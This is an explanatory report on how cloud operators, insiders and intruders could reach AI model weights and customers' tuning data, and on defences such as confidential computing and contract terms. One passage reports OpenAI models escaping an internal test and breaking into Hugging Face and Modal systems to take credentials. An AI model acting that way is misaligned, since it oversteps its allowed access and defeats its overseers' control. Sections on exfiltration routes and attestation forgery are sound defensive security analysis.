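Most of the debate about weight security uses a vocabulary that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND sorted attackers into five tiers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at each level can probably stop attackers in the matching tier:

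| Tier | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | SL4 |
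| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

The scheme needs to be applied carefully when the possible thief is the cloud operator. A single dishonest administrator belongs in tier 3. Amazon acting as a company has far more people and money, but it would hardly need them because its staff already run the machines. A data centre could therefore withstand outside attacks by state hackers and still fail to protect the weights from its owner.

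RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with authorised access. Selling a model through three clouds in dozens of regions makes both harder. A developer can still use its contracts to limit which regions hold its weights and to ask for a list, by job role, of everyone who can open them. None of the three operators appears to publish which of RAND's security levels its AI service meets.

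Later work has mostly focused on the top level, SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, called for a national effort to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 specific controls for that level, building on the US government's standard catalogue of security measures. It aims for 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to change. It would be a mistake to assume that a cloud region serving Claude or GPT-6 today is close to SL5.

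*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further than RAND on limiting copies. It suggests keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, with security, including against insiders, that another party can verify. The aim is to let governments monitor how countries use AI, but the requirement would also suit a developer placing its weights with a competitor. Cloud companies do nearly the opposite when they sell AI models, since customers want them served nearby.

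RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, applies the five tiers to the know-how behind AI models. It identifies 44 kinds of attack, compared with 38 in the earlier report. A company can keep weights in a few secure places, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. When a cloud operator holds the weights, its engineers have to make the model run well on their machines, and they may learn a good deal about its design without copying the weights.

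### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

The most detailed public argument about operator access appeared in November 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion site. Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had made a promise it couldn't keep while Amazon, Google and Microsoft held its weights. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.) Habryka, who runs the site, relied on five premises:

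1. Anthropic promised to make models under its ASL-3 standard "highly protected" against most attackers, and its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams.
2. The exceptions to that promise don't cover Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
3. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of cloud regions that offer Claude.
4. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of the companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
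5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all five are true, Anthropic was breaking its policy. Habryka complained that Anthropic's written promise didn't match what it was doing, though he didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a change to the policy on 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy.

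These replies depend on who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A literal reading could include a Google engineer who maintains the machines. Habryka estimated that such a broad definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he would have expected 50 to 100.

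Karnofsky answered that he had meant people authorised to access the weights themselves, most of whom would work at Anthropic. This makes the number more reasonable but weakens Anthropic's defence. An Amazon executive presumably isn't authorised to access Claude's weights, so on Karnofsky's reading that executive isn't a sophisticated insider. The exclusion then doesn't apply, and Anthropic needs controls that would stop the executive. Karnofsky thought people in that position would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he wasn't confident.

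Anthropic had another possible defence, which neither reply used. The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that a list of ten could hardly include Amazon and Google, and that a theft by the operator wouldn't need such attacks anyway. But the exclusion applies to groups based on their capabilities, whatever method they use. Google employs some of the world's best-known finders of software flaws, so it isn't absurd to count the largest cloud companies among the ten most capable non-state groups. Habryka's second premise is therefore weaker than he suggests, though a reader of the policy is unlikely to have guessed that "corporate espionage teams" excluded the companies with the best opportunity to spy.

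Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the old definitions now matter less than the facts behind the dispute.

### Could a cloud company take the weights, and would it?

A commenter challenged Habryka's claim about physical access by pointing to Nitro, the hardware and software that runs AWS's virtual machines. AWS says it designed Nitro so that none of its staff, even senior ones, can get into a customer's machine. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He also pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need in order to resist such people, which suggested to him that data centres didn't yet meet that standard.

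Nitro is good evidence that a technician with physical access to a server can't simply copy Claude's weights. It is weaker evidence that Amazon as a company can't, because Amazon designs Nitro and could change it. Nitro keeps AWS's staff out of machines that belong to a customer, but on Bedrock AWS's own service team operates the accounts that hold Claude's weights, so AWS is in effect both the cloud operator and the customer. Anthropic's protection there depends on how tightly that team has restricted its own permissions.

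A determined cloud company could probably get the weights of a model it hosts, unless it has built the service specifically to prevent this. Why it would want to is much less clear. In late 2025, Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt to get the weights worth the risk within a year. These are one person's guesses, and Karnofsky doubted that the companies have any teams for stealing from partners.

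Habryka also sketched a case in which theft might pay. In it, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, so the expected gain is 3% of the company's market value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, theft pays only if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. At a 50% chance, the limit falls to 6%.

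Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that this isn't how such a decision would work. Stealing the weights would almost certainly be a serious crime, and executives could go to prison. Habryka answered with Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite enormous legal risks. That case shows that large companies sometimes commit fraud, but the cloud companies have less incentive to steal weights than Volkswagen had to cheat. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, so a theft could damage their own investment. All three companies also hold the secrets of their other cloud customers, who would have good reason to leave after a theft. Microsoft has even less reason to steal from OpenAI, because its licence already covers the weights.

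A company that wanted to copy a rival's model could also use distillation, an easier method in which it sends the model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't reproduce the whole model, but it requires no access to the weights and leaves the company with no stolen file to explain.

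The deterrents only work if the thief expects to get caught. The size of the weights helps to expose outsiders, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that a thief could make the file much smaller, which weakens that protection. It was never very strong against the operator, because the operator runs both the network and the monitoring. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras in these data centres, or access logs that the operator couldn't alter.

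A theft would still be hard to keep secret. To gain anything from Claude's weights, a competitor would have to let its researchers study them or use them in training, and any of those researchers could talk. This makes an organised theft by one of the three companies unlikely, but a developer has to rely more on the company's interests than on anything the developer can check.

A dishonest employee, or an outsider using an employee's permissions, is probably a more likely danger. Neither needs an executive's approval or has a cloud business to lose. One of Habryka's commenters noted that criminals commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. If Anthropic's standard doesn't cover people with access to the weights, it may also protect less well than it appears to against criminals who take over those people's accounts.

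### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

The best-documented failure at a large cloud operator happened at Microsoft in 2023, and a US government inquiry examined it in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft used to vouch for people logging in. With it they could forge passes that Microsoft's email service accepted. They read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

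Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A separate flaw let it open business and government accounts as well, so a single stolen key gave access to many customers' accounts.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence with more detailed logs and had written its own alert to search them. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories about the theft of the key, but by March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the hackers had got it. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an explanation of the theft on its website for months after admitting to the Board that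 the explanation was wrong.

The State Department caught the theft that Microsoft had missed because it had logs of its own mailboxes. A model developer whose contract gives it no record of who opened its weights couldn't catch a theft this way.

The case offers little direct evidence about the security of weights. The key opened mailboxes, and nothing in the Board's findings suggests that it opened the storage where Microsoft keeps OpenAI's models. Microsoft has also had three years to improve. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a Board member, describes significant efforts by Microsoft to fix old weaknesses. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but stressed that he wasn't confident. The Board's findings give that suspicion some support, but they concern login systems in 2023, not data centres today.

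### Breaches of companies that host AI models

The closest case to a theft of tuned weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and tunes AI models, mainly open ones, for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. At first it said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or training data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that on 9 November the company said the intruder had reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited number of accounts. Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder got the credentials.

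A second breach followed within weeks. Attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines and reached those machines through it on 24 October. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Customers who had assessed only Fireworks' own security would have missed this route. A developer should ask its cloud operator whether any part of the tuning service runs on another company's machines.

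"Incomplete model weights" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training, or parts of finished files. Fireworks hasn't said whose weights they were. Where a customer had tuned an open model, the base weights were already public and only the customer's changes were at risk. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Fireworks afterwards moved some training jobs to a separate environment with extra protection and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. These steps suggest that Fireworks saw its training systems as part of the problem.

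The Fireworks breach shows that intruders can reach a tuning service's stored weights through the host's own credentials, and that a host's first statement may be too reassuring. AWS, Microsoft and Google would not necessarily fail in the same way, since Fireworks is a much younger company, founded in 2022.

The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes this growing trade. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that victims have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The buyers use a model at someone else's expense, but they don't get a copy, and the operator can cut them off. For now, reselling access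 is a quicker way for ordinary criminals to make money than stealing weights, which they would have to run or sell themselves.

In another breach, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker involved. They reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The OpenAI models also reached systems at Modal Labs, which rents out cloud computing power for AI. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the weakness was in a customer's code and that Modal's own systems had no flaw.

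If Modal's account is right, its isolation confined the damage to one customer, which is what a model developer needs when customers supply code for a tuning job. The incident also makes RAND's tiers harder to apply, because RAND measured attackers by their number of skilled people, time and money, and AI agents can supply the skill without the people. A cloud operator that was safe from small criminal groups in 2024 may not be safe from groups of the same size now.

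As of early December 2026, no theft of a closed model's base weights from AWS, Microsoft or Google is publicly known. The Fireworks breach is the closest case, but Fireworks hasn't said that the intruders took a complete model or that any of the weights came from a closed one. The lack of known thefts is only modest evidence that the large operators' defences work, because neither Anthropic nor its customers would see any difference in Claude's answers if someone copied the model from a server.

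## Reducing what the developer has to take on trust

A developer may never find out that someone has copied its model from a cloud operator's server, so it has good reason to limit what the operator could copy. It can give the operator access to fewer weights, use hardware that prevents the operator from reading them, or run the service itself and leave only sales to the operator. Each option means less revenue, a slower service or more engineering work. AWS and Google have also begun placing closed models in customers' own buildings, which gives the developer more to worry about.

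### Putting fewer weights within reach

A developer can allow tuning only for small or old models, which are worth less to a thief, but customers then get a weaker model. The benefit is also limited because the operator usually serves the newest models too. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Bedrock serves Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Customers apparently can't tune either, but AWS still needs the weights on its serving machines.

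Hu and colleagues found that storing only adapters reduces quality very little. The main drawback is speed, because an operator that can't merge the adapter into the base weights has to do a little extra calculation for each request.

A developer that limits the regions where its model runs loses sales to customers who need their data to stay in a particular country. It can reduce this loss by selling the model in more places than it runs. Anthropic lists 27 AWS Regions where customers can call Claude through one of Bedrock's two endpoints, but only seven where they can directly choose to have the request handled in that Region alone. Elsewhere, AWS may send the request to another Region. The number of Regions where Claude is sold is therefore a poor guide to how many hold its weights, which weakens Habryka's inference from that number.

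Ending tuning altogether leaves no training machines, checkpoints or tuned copies to protect, but it gives customers a reason to switch to open-weight models, which they can tune freely. AWS already lets customers tune open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese model Qwen, through a route it opened in February 2026.

The available evidence does not show that security motivated the limits developers have set so far. Google says it prefers adapters because they cost less. The published passages of OpenAI's email about closing its tuning service give no reason, and Anthropic is not known to have said that it kept newer Claude models out of Bedrock tuning to protect their weights.

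### How a confidential tuning job would work

A contract limits what the operator is allowed to do with the weights, while confidential computing limits what it is able to do. The most useful public design is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular.) The design covers only serving a model, but its main steps could work for tuning as well:

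1. The developer encrypts the base weights and uploads only the encrypted file. A key service holds the key that opens it.
2. The operator starts an agreed training program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprint and the public key.
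4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key, so that only this program can use it.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory. The customer can check the attestation too, and release its training examples in the same way.
6. The program trains an adapter and encrypts it before sending it out. Only an approved serving program can get the key to open it.

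Someone who copied the operator's disks would then have only encrypted files. A developer that runs the key service also gets its own record of every request to decrypt the weights. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a program needs it. That might suit tuning better than serving, because a tuning job normally needs the key only at the start.

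Attestation proves which program is running, but that program could still be badly written or malicious. The developer therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it. One way to check the match is for the developer and the operator to compile the code separately and compare the results. An operator that builds the program alone could add a hidden function that leaks the weights.

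The developer also has to withdraw its approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, pass the attestation check and use the flaw to take the weights.

### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Location | Main weakness | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's account on the operator's cloud | The operator, or an intruder with the developer's administrator login, could get around the rules | Least |
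| Developer's own machines | Attackers could target the outside connection or flaws in the key service | Must build and guard the service |
| Inside the sealed environment | The environment may have nowhere permanent to store the key | Probably the most |

A key service on the operator's cloud protects the weights from many outsiders, but it is a poor defence against the operator. AWS says it designed its key service so that its staff have no technical way to reach customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still advise against relying on the operator's key service to keep the operator out. They read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring the key to stay inside the sealed environment.

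### What training adds

Large models don't fit on one chip, so a training job spreads the work over many chips that constantly exchange data over links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design. In a tuning job, the links carry intermediate results and gradients, which measure how a small change in each trainable number would affect the model's error. Gradients can reveal parts of the training examples. Protection has to cover every chip and every link, and each machine has to prove what it is running before it joins the job.

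Training also saves checkpoints, which the program must encrypt. If the operator pauses a job and resumes it on another machine, that machine needs its own attestation before it can decrypt them. Bedrock lets customers retrieve checkpoints when they tune open-weight models, according to AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs*. That is harmless when the base weights are public, but the developer of a closed model would have to ensure that no checkpoint left the sealed environment with the base weights in it.

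The finished model gives stolen weights another way out. A serving program sends out only answers, so any large outgoing file is suspicious, but a tuning program has a legitimate reason to send out a file of weights, and a corrupted one could hide stolen weights in it. If the service produces only adapters, limiting the file's size helps. In the first section's illustrative model, the adapter takes 168 MB and the base model 140 GB, so a thief would need more than 800 jobs to smuggle out the whole base model, or fewer with compression. If the service produces full copies, a size limit doesn't help, because the normal output already contains nearly everything the developer wants to protect.

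The customer's programs, such as the graders in reinforcement tuning, should run outside the environment that holds the weights. This adds some delay, but it prevents a flaw in a grader from exposing the base model directly.

### Speed and physical attacks

Confidential computing slows a single chip only slightly, by less than 10% for typical language-model requests in 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100. It can slow training across several chips far more. Researchers at the University of Southern California found in 2025 that with four chips, each training step took eight times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another.

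Those experiments trained whole models, whereas adapter tuning sends far fewer gradients between chips when every chip holds a full copy of the base model. In the illustrative model, it sends about 84 million numbers instead of 70 billion. The reduction is smaller when the model is split across chips, because the chips must still exchange intermediate results. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links in hardware at nearly full speed, so the 2025 figures probably overstate the slowdown on current machines.

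Physical attacks are a more serious weakness here, because the operator owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. A dishonest operator with one of these signing keys could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the developer's key service would then release the key that decrypts the weights.

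Intel and AMD don't promise that their processors will stop this kind of attack. RAND's two highest levels call for protection against physical attacks, so a developer aiming for them can't rely on these processors alone. Locked rooms and cameras would make the attack difficult for a single technician, but not for the company that controls the rooms and cameras.

TEE.fail did not target AWS's Nitro system. But AWS designs the hardware that signs Nitro's attestations, so a developer that relies on them is still trusting AWS. With Intel, AMD or Nvidia hardware, a separate company vouches for the machine.

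Developers may adopt confidential computing first for the services they run themselves. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, predicts with about 70% confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch confidential computing services by mid-2027. These services appeal to users mainly because the company can't read their prompts, but the same protections can cover the weights.

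### What AWS promises about Mantle

Mantle is AWS's newer software for running models on Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) explains how Mantle keeps AWS staff away from customers' data. Mantle has no remote-login tools, so staff can't sign in to the machines. AWS must sign and verify every software update before deploying it. The parts that handle weights and prompts also use attestation.

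These measures should stop an engineer from logging in and copying Claude, but they offer less protection against AWS as a company. The post doesn't describe any way for Anthropic to check Mantle's attestations or hold the key to its own weights. Without these, Anthropic has to rely on AWS's description of the protections, which it can't test.

AWS's detailed promise covers customers' data. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog also credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but she doesn't explain that protection. Weights in memory are probably better protected, because a person who can't log in can't easily read them. But this doesn't establish who can open the stored copy from which Mantle loads the weights.

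The phrase "zero operator access" can also mislead. AWS uses it to say that its own staff are kept out. Anthropic's Bedrock page uses it to say that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines, which is no comfort to a developer worried about AWS. There are exceptions for customers too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that its staff may review flagged prompts and answers. (Some customers have a temporary exemption.)

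The promise probably doesn't cover tuning. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says all Bedrock models benefit from Mantle's design, but it is describing how they answer requests. In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* likewise promised zero operator access on Bedrock "during inference" (while a model is answering).

AWS's instructions do send tuning jobs for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, through a web address with "mantle" in its name. AWS also lists permissions for creating tuning jobs and importing custom weights through Mantle. But a job sent to that address can run elsewhere. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* explains that the name refers to the endpoint, not to a separate engine.

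Bedrock's older tuning jobs ran on SageMaker. AWS's list of services designed with zero operator access includes EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, but not SageMaker or Bedrock. The list gives only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that those two services lack this design. A developer negotiating a new tuning service should ask AWS to state in the contract whether the training machines have the same restrictions as Mantle, and who can sign the software that runs on them.

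### Services the developer runs itself

A developer can avoid many of these questions by running the service itself and letting the cloud company sell it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes such an arrangement, in which Anthropic runs the models and AWS handles logins, permissions and billing. This service doesn't require a copy of Claude in an account that the Bedrock team runs.

The weights may still be on another company's hardware, because Anthropic says it may send requests to its "primary cloud". But Anthropic is then the customer renting the machines, so the cloud's customer protections apply to it. If it rents from AWS, Nitro is meant to keep AWS's staff out of those machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how a customer can also shut out its own staff.

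Many of the drawbacks fall on customers, whose prompts and answers go to Anthropic and may leave AWS. The AWS Region they choose doesn't determine where Claude runs. They can pay 10% more to keep processing in the United States, but the only other option is worldwide, so a European company can't require processing to stay in Europe. Anthropic advises organisations that need certain US government security approvals, or that want AWS alone to process their data, to use Bedrock instead. In return for these drawbacks, Claude Platform customers get new models on the day Anthropic releases them.

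Anthropic doesn't list tuning among the features of Claude Platform on AWS. If it added tuning there, it could inspect training files, stop harmful jobs and count every tuned copy, none of which it can do on Bedrock. But customers would have to trust it with their training examples, which AWS currently promises not to share with Anthropic.

Anthropic also operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so Microsoft appears to sell access to Claude without running it, unlike with OpenAI's models. That doesn't show who owns the machines. If Anthropic rents them from Azure, Microsoft could still hold Claude's weights, as Habryka said it did.

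A developer that runs its own service reduces its exposure only if that service replaces an outside company that holds the weights. Anthropic still sells Claude through Bedrock, so AWS has a copy. OpenAI would find it even harder to switch, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032.

### Closed models in customers' buildings

On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could for the first time run Claude in their own data centres. The product, AWS AI Factories, is a private set of AWS machines for one customer or a group it chooses. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

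The three ways of buying Claude through AWS expose the weights to different people:

| | Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | AWS AI Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the service | AWS | Anthropic | AWS |
| Where the machines are | AWS's data centres | Data centres Anthropic chooses | Customer's data centre |
| Outsiders closest to the weights | AWS's staff | Staff of any company hosting Anthropic | AWS's staff and the customer's |
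| Tuning for Claude | Apparently no new jobs | Not among the listed features | None known |

An AI Factory keeps the customer's prompts on the customer's premises but doesn't give the customer control of the model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claude on-premises* that the customer still depends on both AWS and Anthropic. For Anthropic, the arrangement means that the customer's guards, technicians and visitors might also get near the hardware. Amazon suggests that government agencies could share an AI Factory as part of a national AI programme. A state could then have the machines holding Claude's weights in a building it controls.

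Each additional site also adds risk. If 20 sites each had an independent 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 9.5%.

AWS's answer is Nitro v7, a new version of its security hardware. Amazon says the hardware provides zero operator access for both AWS's own Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips, and that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Amazon gives Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed the move. The hardware therefore seems to have mattered in the negotiations, which is some evidence that Anthropic examined the risk. But outsiders can't tell what Anthropic required or how well Nitro v7 resists someone with long, private access to a machine.

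It isn't clear who holds the keys to Claude's weights in an AI Factory. Anthropic would be best protected if it held the keys itself and released them only to software it had approved. It could then refuse to release a key after a suspicious restart, although that wouldn't remove weights already in memory. If AWS held the keys instead, the weights would be protected from the customer, but Anthropic would have to rely on AWS, as it does with Bedrock.

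Google has offered Gemini on customers' premises since 2025 through Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's building. Nvidia said its confidential computing would protect both the customer's data and the model. Nvidia also mentioned fine-tuning data, but that doesn't establish which Gemini models, if any, customers can now tune there. Customers would need to ask Google about that and about who controls the encryption keys.

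One version of Google Distributed Cloud can run with no connection to Google or the internet. That suits an intelligence agency, but Google can't monitor the machines remotely or require them to request a key from its own data centres. Anything needed to decrypt Gemini's weights after a restart therefore has to be kept on site.

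## Checking what the customer has to take on trust

A customer has less bargaining power than Anthropic or OpenAI. It usually has to accept the operator's standard terms, and it can't ask for changes to the machines. But before it uploads anything, it can find out which of the operator's promises it can test and consider what would happen if the others were false.

Suppose a German hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. It has 2,000 past letters, each paired with the notes it was based on. The data includes diagnoses, medicines and details of patients' lives. In December 2026, the hospital is considering Claude on Bedrock, an OpenAI model on Azure and Gemini on Google Cloud.

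### A procedure for sensitive training data

1. Check that the operator still accepts tuning jobs for the model, where the jobs run, and how long the tuned model will remain available.
2. Remove names and other identifying details from the examples, and leave out patients whom someone could recognise anyway.
3. Save dated copies of the operator's promises, and ask for written answers where the wording is unclear.
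4. Set up a separate AWS account, Azure subscription or Google Cloud project for the job, with its own permissions, logs and encryption key.
5. Run the whole job once with invented patients, then check the logs, withdraw the key and delete the model.
6. Add some invented patients to the real examples, tune the model, and test whether it repeats them before giving staff access.
7. Delete the uploaded file and any checkpoints the hospital doesn't need.

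The rehearsal can be small (Azure accepts a file of ten examples), and it lets the hospital find a wrong setting while only fake data is at risk. Removing identifying details matters most, because it is the only precaution that still protects patients if the operator breaks its promises.

### Which models the hospital could tune

The hospital can't get past the first step with Claude on Bedrock, because customers apparently can't start new Claude tuning jobs. It could tune one of Amazon's own Nova models, but then Amazon would be both developer and cloud operator. It could also use a newer Claude model without tuning and put a few sample letters in each prompt. That would create no tuned model, but every request would send patients' data to AWS, so the hospital would need to know how long AWS keeps prompts.

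On Azure, the hospital could tune GPT-4.1 with Standard training in Sweden, after checking that Microsoft still offers it there. It should avoid Global Training, which can move data and weights to another region. If the hospital started using the model in mid-January, it would have nine months before Microsoft's planned shutdown of the model.

On Google Cloud, the hospital would do better to tune Gemini 2.5 Flash than the newer 3.5 Flash, unless Google confirms in writing that tuning 3.5 Flash would keep the data in the European Union.

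### What a tuned model can repeat

AWS warns that tuned models "can replay some of the fine tuning data" in their answers. Tuning makes the wording of the hospital's letters more likely to appear in the model's output. Repeating standard phrases that occur in hundreds of letters reveals nothing about any one patient, but a rare detail may occur in only one letter, and the model can predict it well only by memorising it. Each extra pass through the file gives the model another chance to memorise such details.

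Suppose a receptionist isn't allowed to open patients' records but can use the letter-writing tool. The receptionist types a few facts about a retired organ builder with a rare lung disease, and the model adds a diagnosis from that patient's real letter. Anyone who can query the tuned model may be able to learn some of its training data this way, without breaking into anything. If the hospital put the model behind a public chatbot, that would include members of the public. Deleting the organ builder's name from the training file wouldn't have helped, because the job and the disease are enough to identify the patient.

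The hospital could measure this by adding 20 invented patients to the file, each with a random eight-digit implant number. After tuning, it would give the model the start of each invented letter and check whether the model supplies the right number. Even one correct number would be strong evidence of memorisation, because a single guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

A clean result is less informative. If the model repeats any given record with probability p, the chance that it repeats none of the 20 is

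(1 − p)^20

This stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%, so a model that passes a test with 20 invented patients could still repeat details of about 280 of the 2,000 real ones. With 100 invented patients, the figure falls to about 60. Both figures assume that real letters are as easy to extract as invented ones, and someone who tries more prompts than the hospital did might extract more.

### Six promises and the evidence for them

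The quotations in this table come from AWS's and Microsoft's documentation and AWS's service terms. The AWS column applies to any model that customers can still tune on Bedrock.

| Promise | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't see the training data | Not "distributed to third parties" | "NOT available to OpenAI" | Doesn't apply, because Google is the developer |
| No use for other models | Not used "for any other purpose" | No training of generative foundation models "without your permission or instruction" | No use to improve models without permission |
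| Sole use of the tuned model | "Exclusive use" | "Available exclusively for your use" | Adapter kept in storage set aside for the customer (2023 design) |
| Storage region | Customer picks from the Regions on offer | "Within the same geography as the resource" | Weights stay in the chosen location |
| Deletion | Training data not stored "once the fine tuning job completes" | Customer can delete data and models "at any time" | Temporary checkpoints deleted within 30 days (2023 design) |
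| Continued availability | At least six months between the Legacy date and end of life, with exceptions | GPT-4.1: tuned versions until 14 October 2027 | Until Google retires the base model |

The hospital can partly check who reads the training file. On AWS and Google Cloud, it can log access to its own storage bucket. The log should show the tuning service reading the file during the job, but it can't show what happens to the copy on the training machines. On Azure, the hospital loses track of the file sooner if it uploads it directly to Microsoft's service. If Microsoft passed the letters to OpenAI, the hospital's logs probably wouldn't reveal it.

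Outside auditors' reports cover some of what the customer can't see. Customers of all three operators can get these reports, sometimes under a confidentiality agreement. A common type, called SOC 2 Type II, describes the auditor's tests of whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. The hospital should check that the report covers the tuning service and read any failures it lists. Because auditors test samples, a report that lists no failures can't rule out that an engineer read a file.

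Microsoft promises not to use the data for other models unless the customer gives permission, so the hospital should make sure that no employee has agreed to share data. AWS says it won't use the data to train its "base Titan models", an older Amazon family. It doesn't mention Nova, but its promise not to use the data for any other purpose should cover Nova too.

The hospital can also use the invented patients to check this promise. If a later Gemini or GPT model could supply an implant number that existed only in the hospital's file, someone had almost certainly broken the promise. Failure to supply the number would be very weak evidence that the promise was kept, because a model can train on a text without memorising it.

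To check that it alone uses the tuned model, the hospital can list everyone with access and review their requests. On Bedrock, it can also check the records of its encryption key's use and ask AWS about any key request that doesn't match its own activity. A copy taken from a machine's memory would not appear in any of these records.

The hospital can save its region settings as evidence, but it can't see which building processes its prompts. Even with a Standard deployment, Microsoft's promise lets it process prompts in another region of the same "geography", an area that can contain several regions. A hospital whose rules require a single region would need a stronger commitment.

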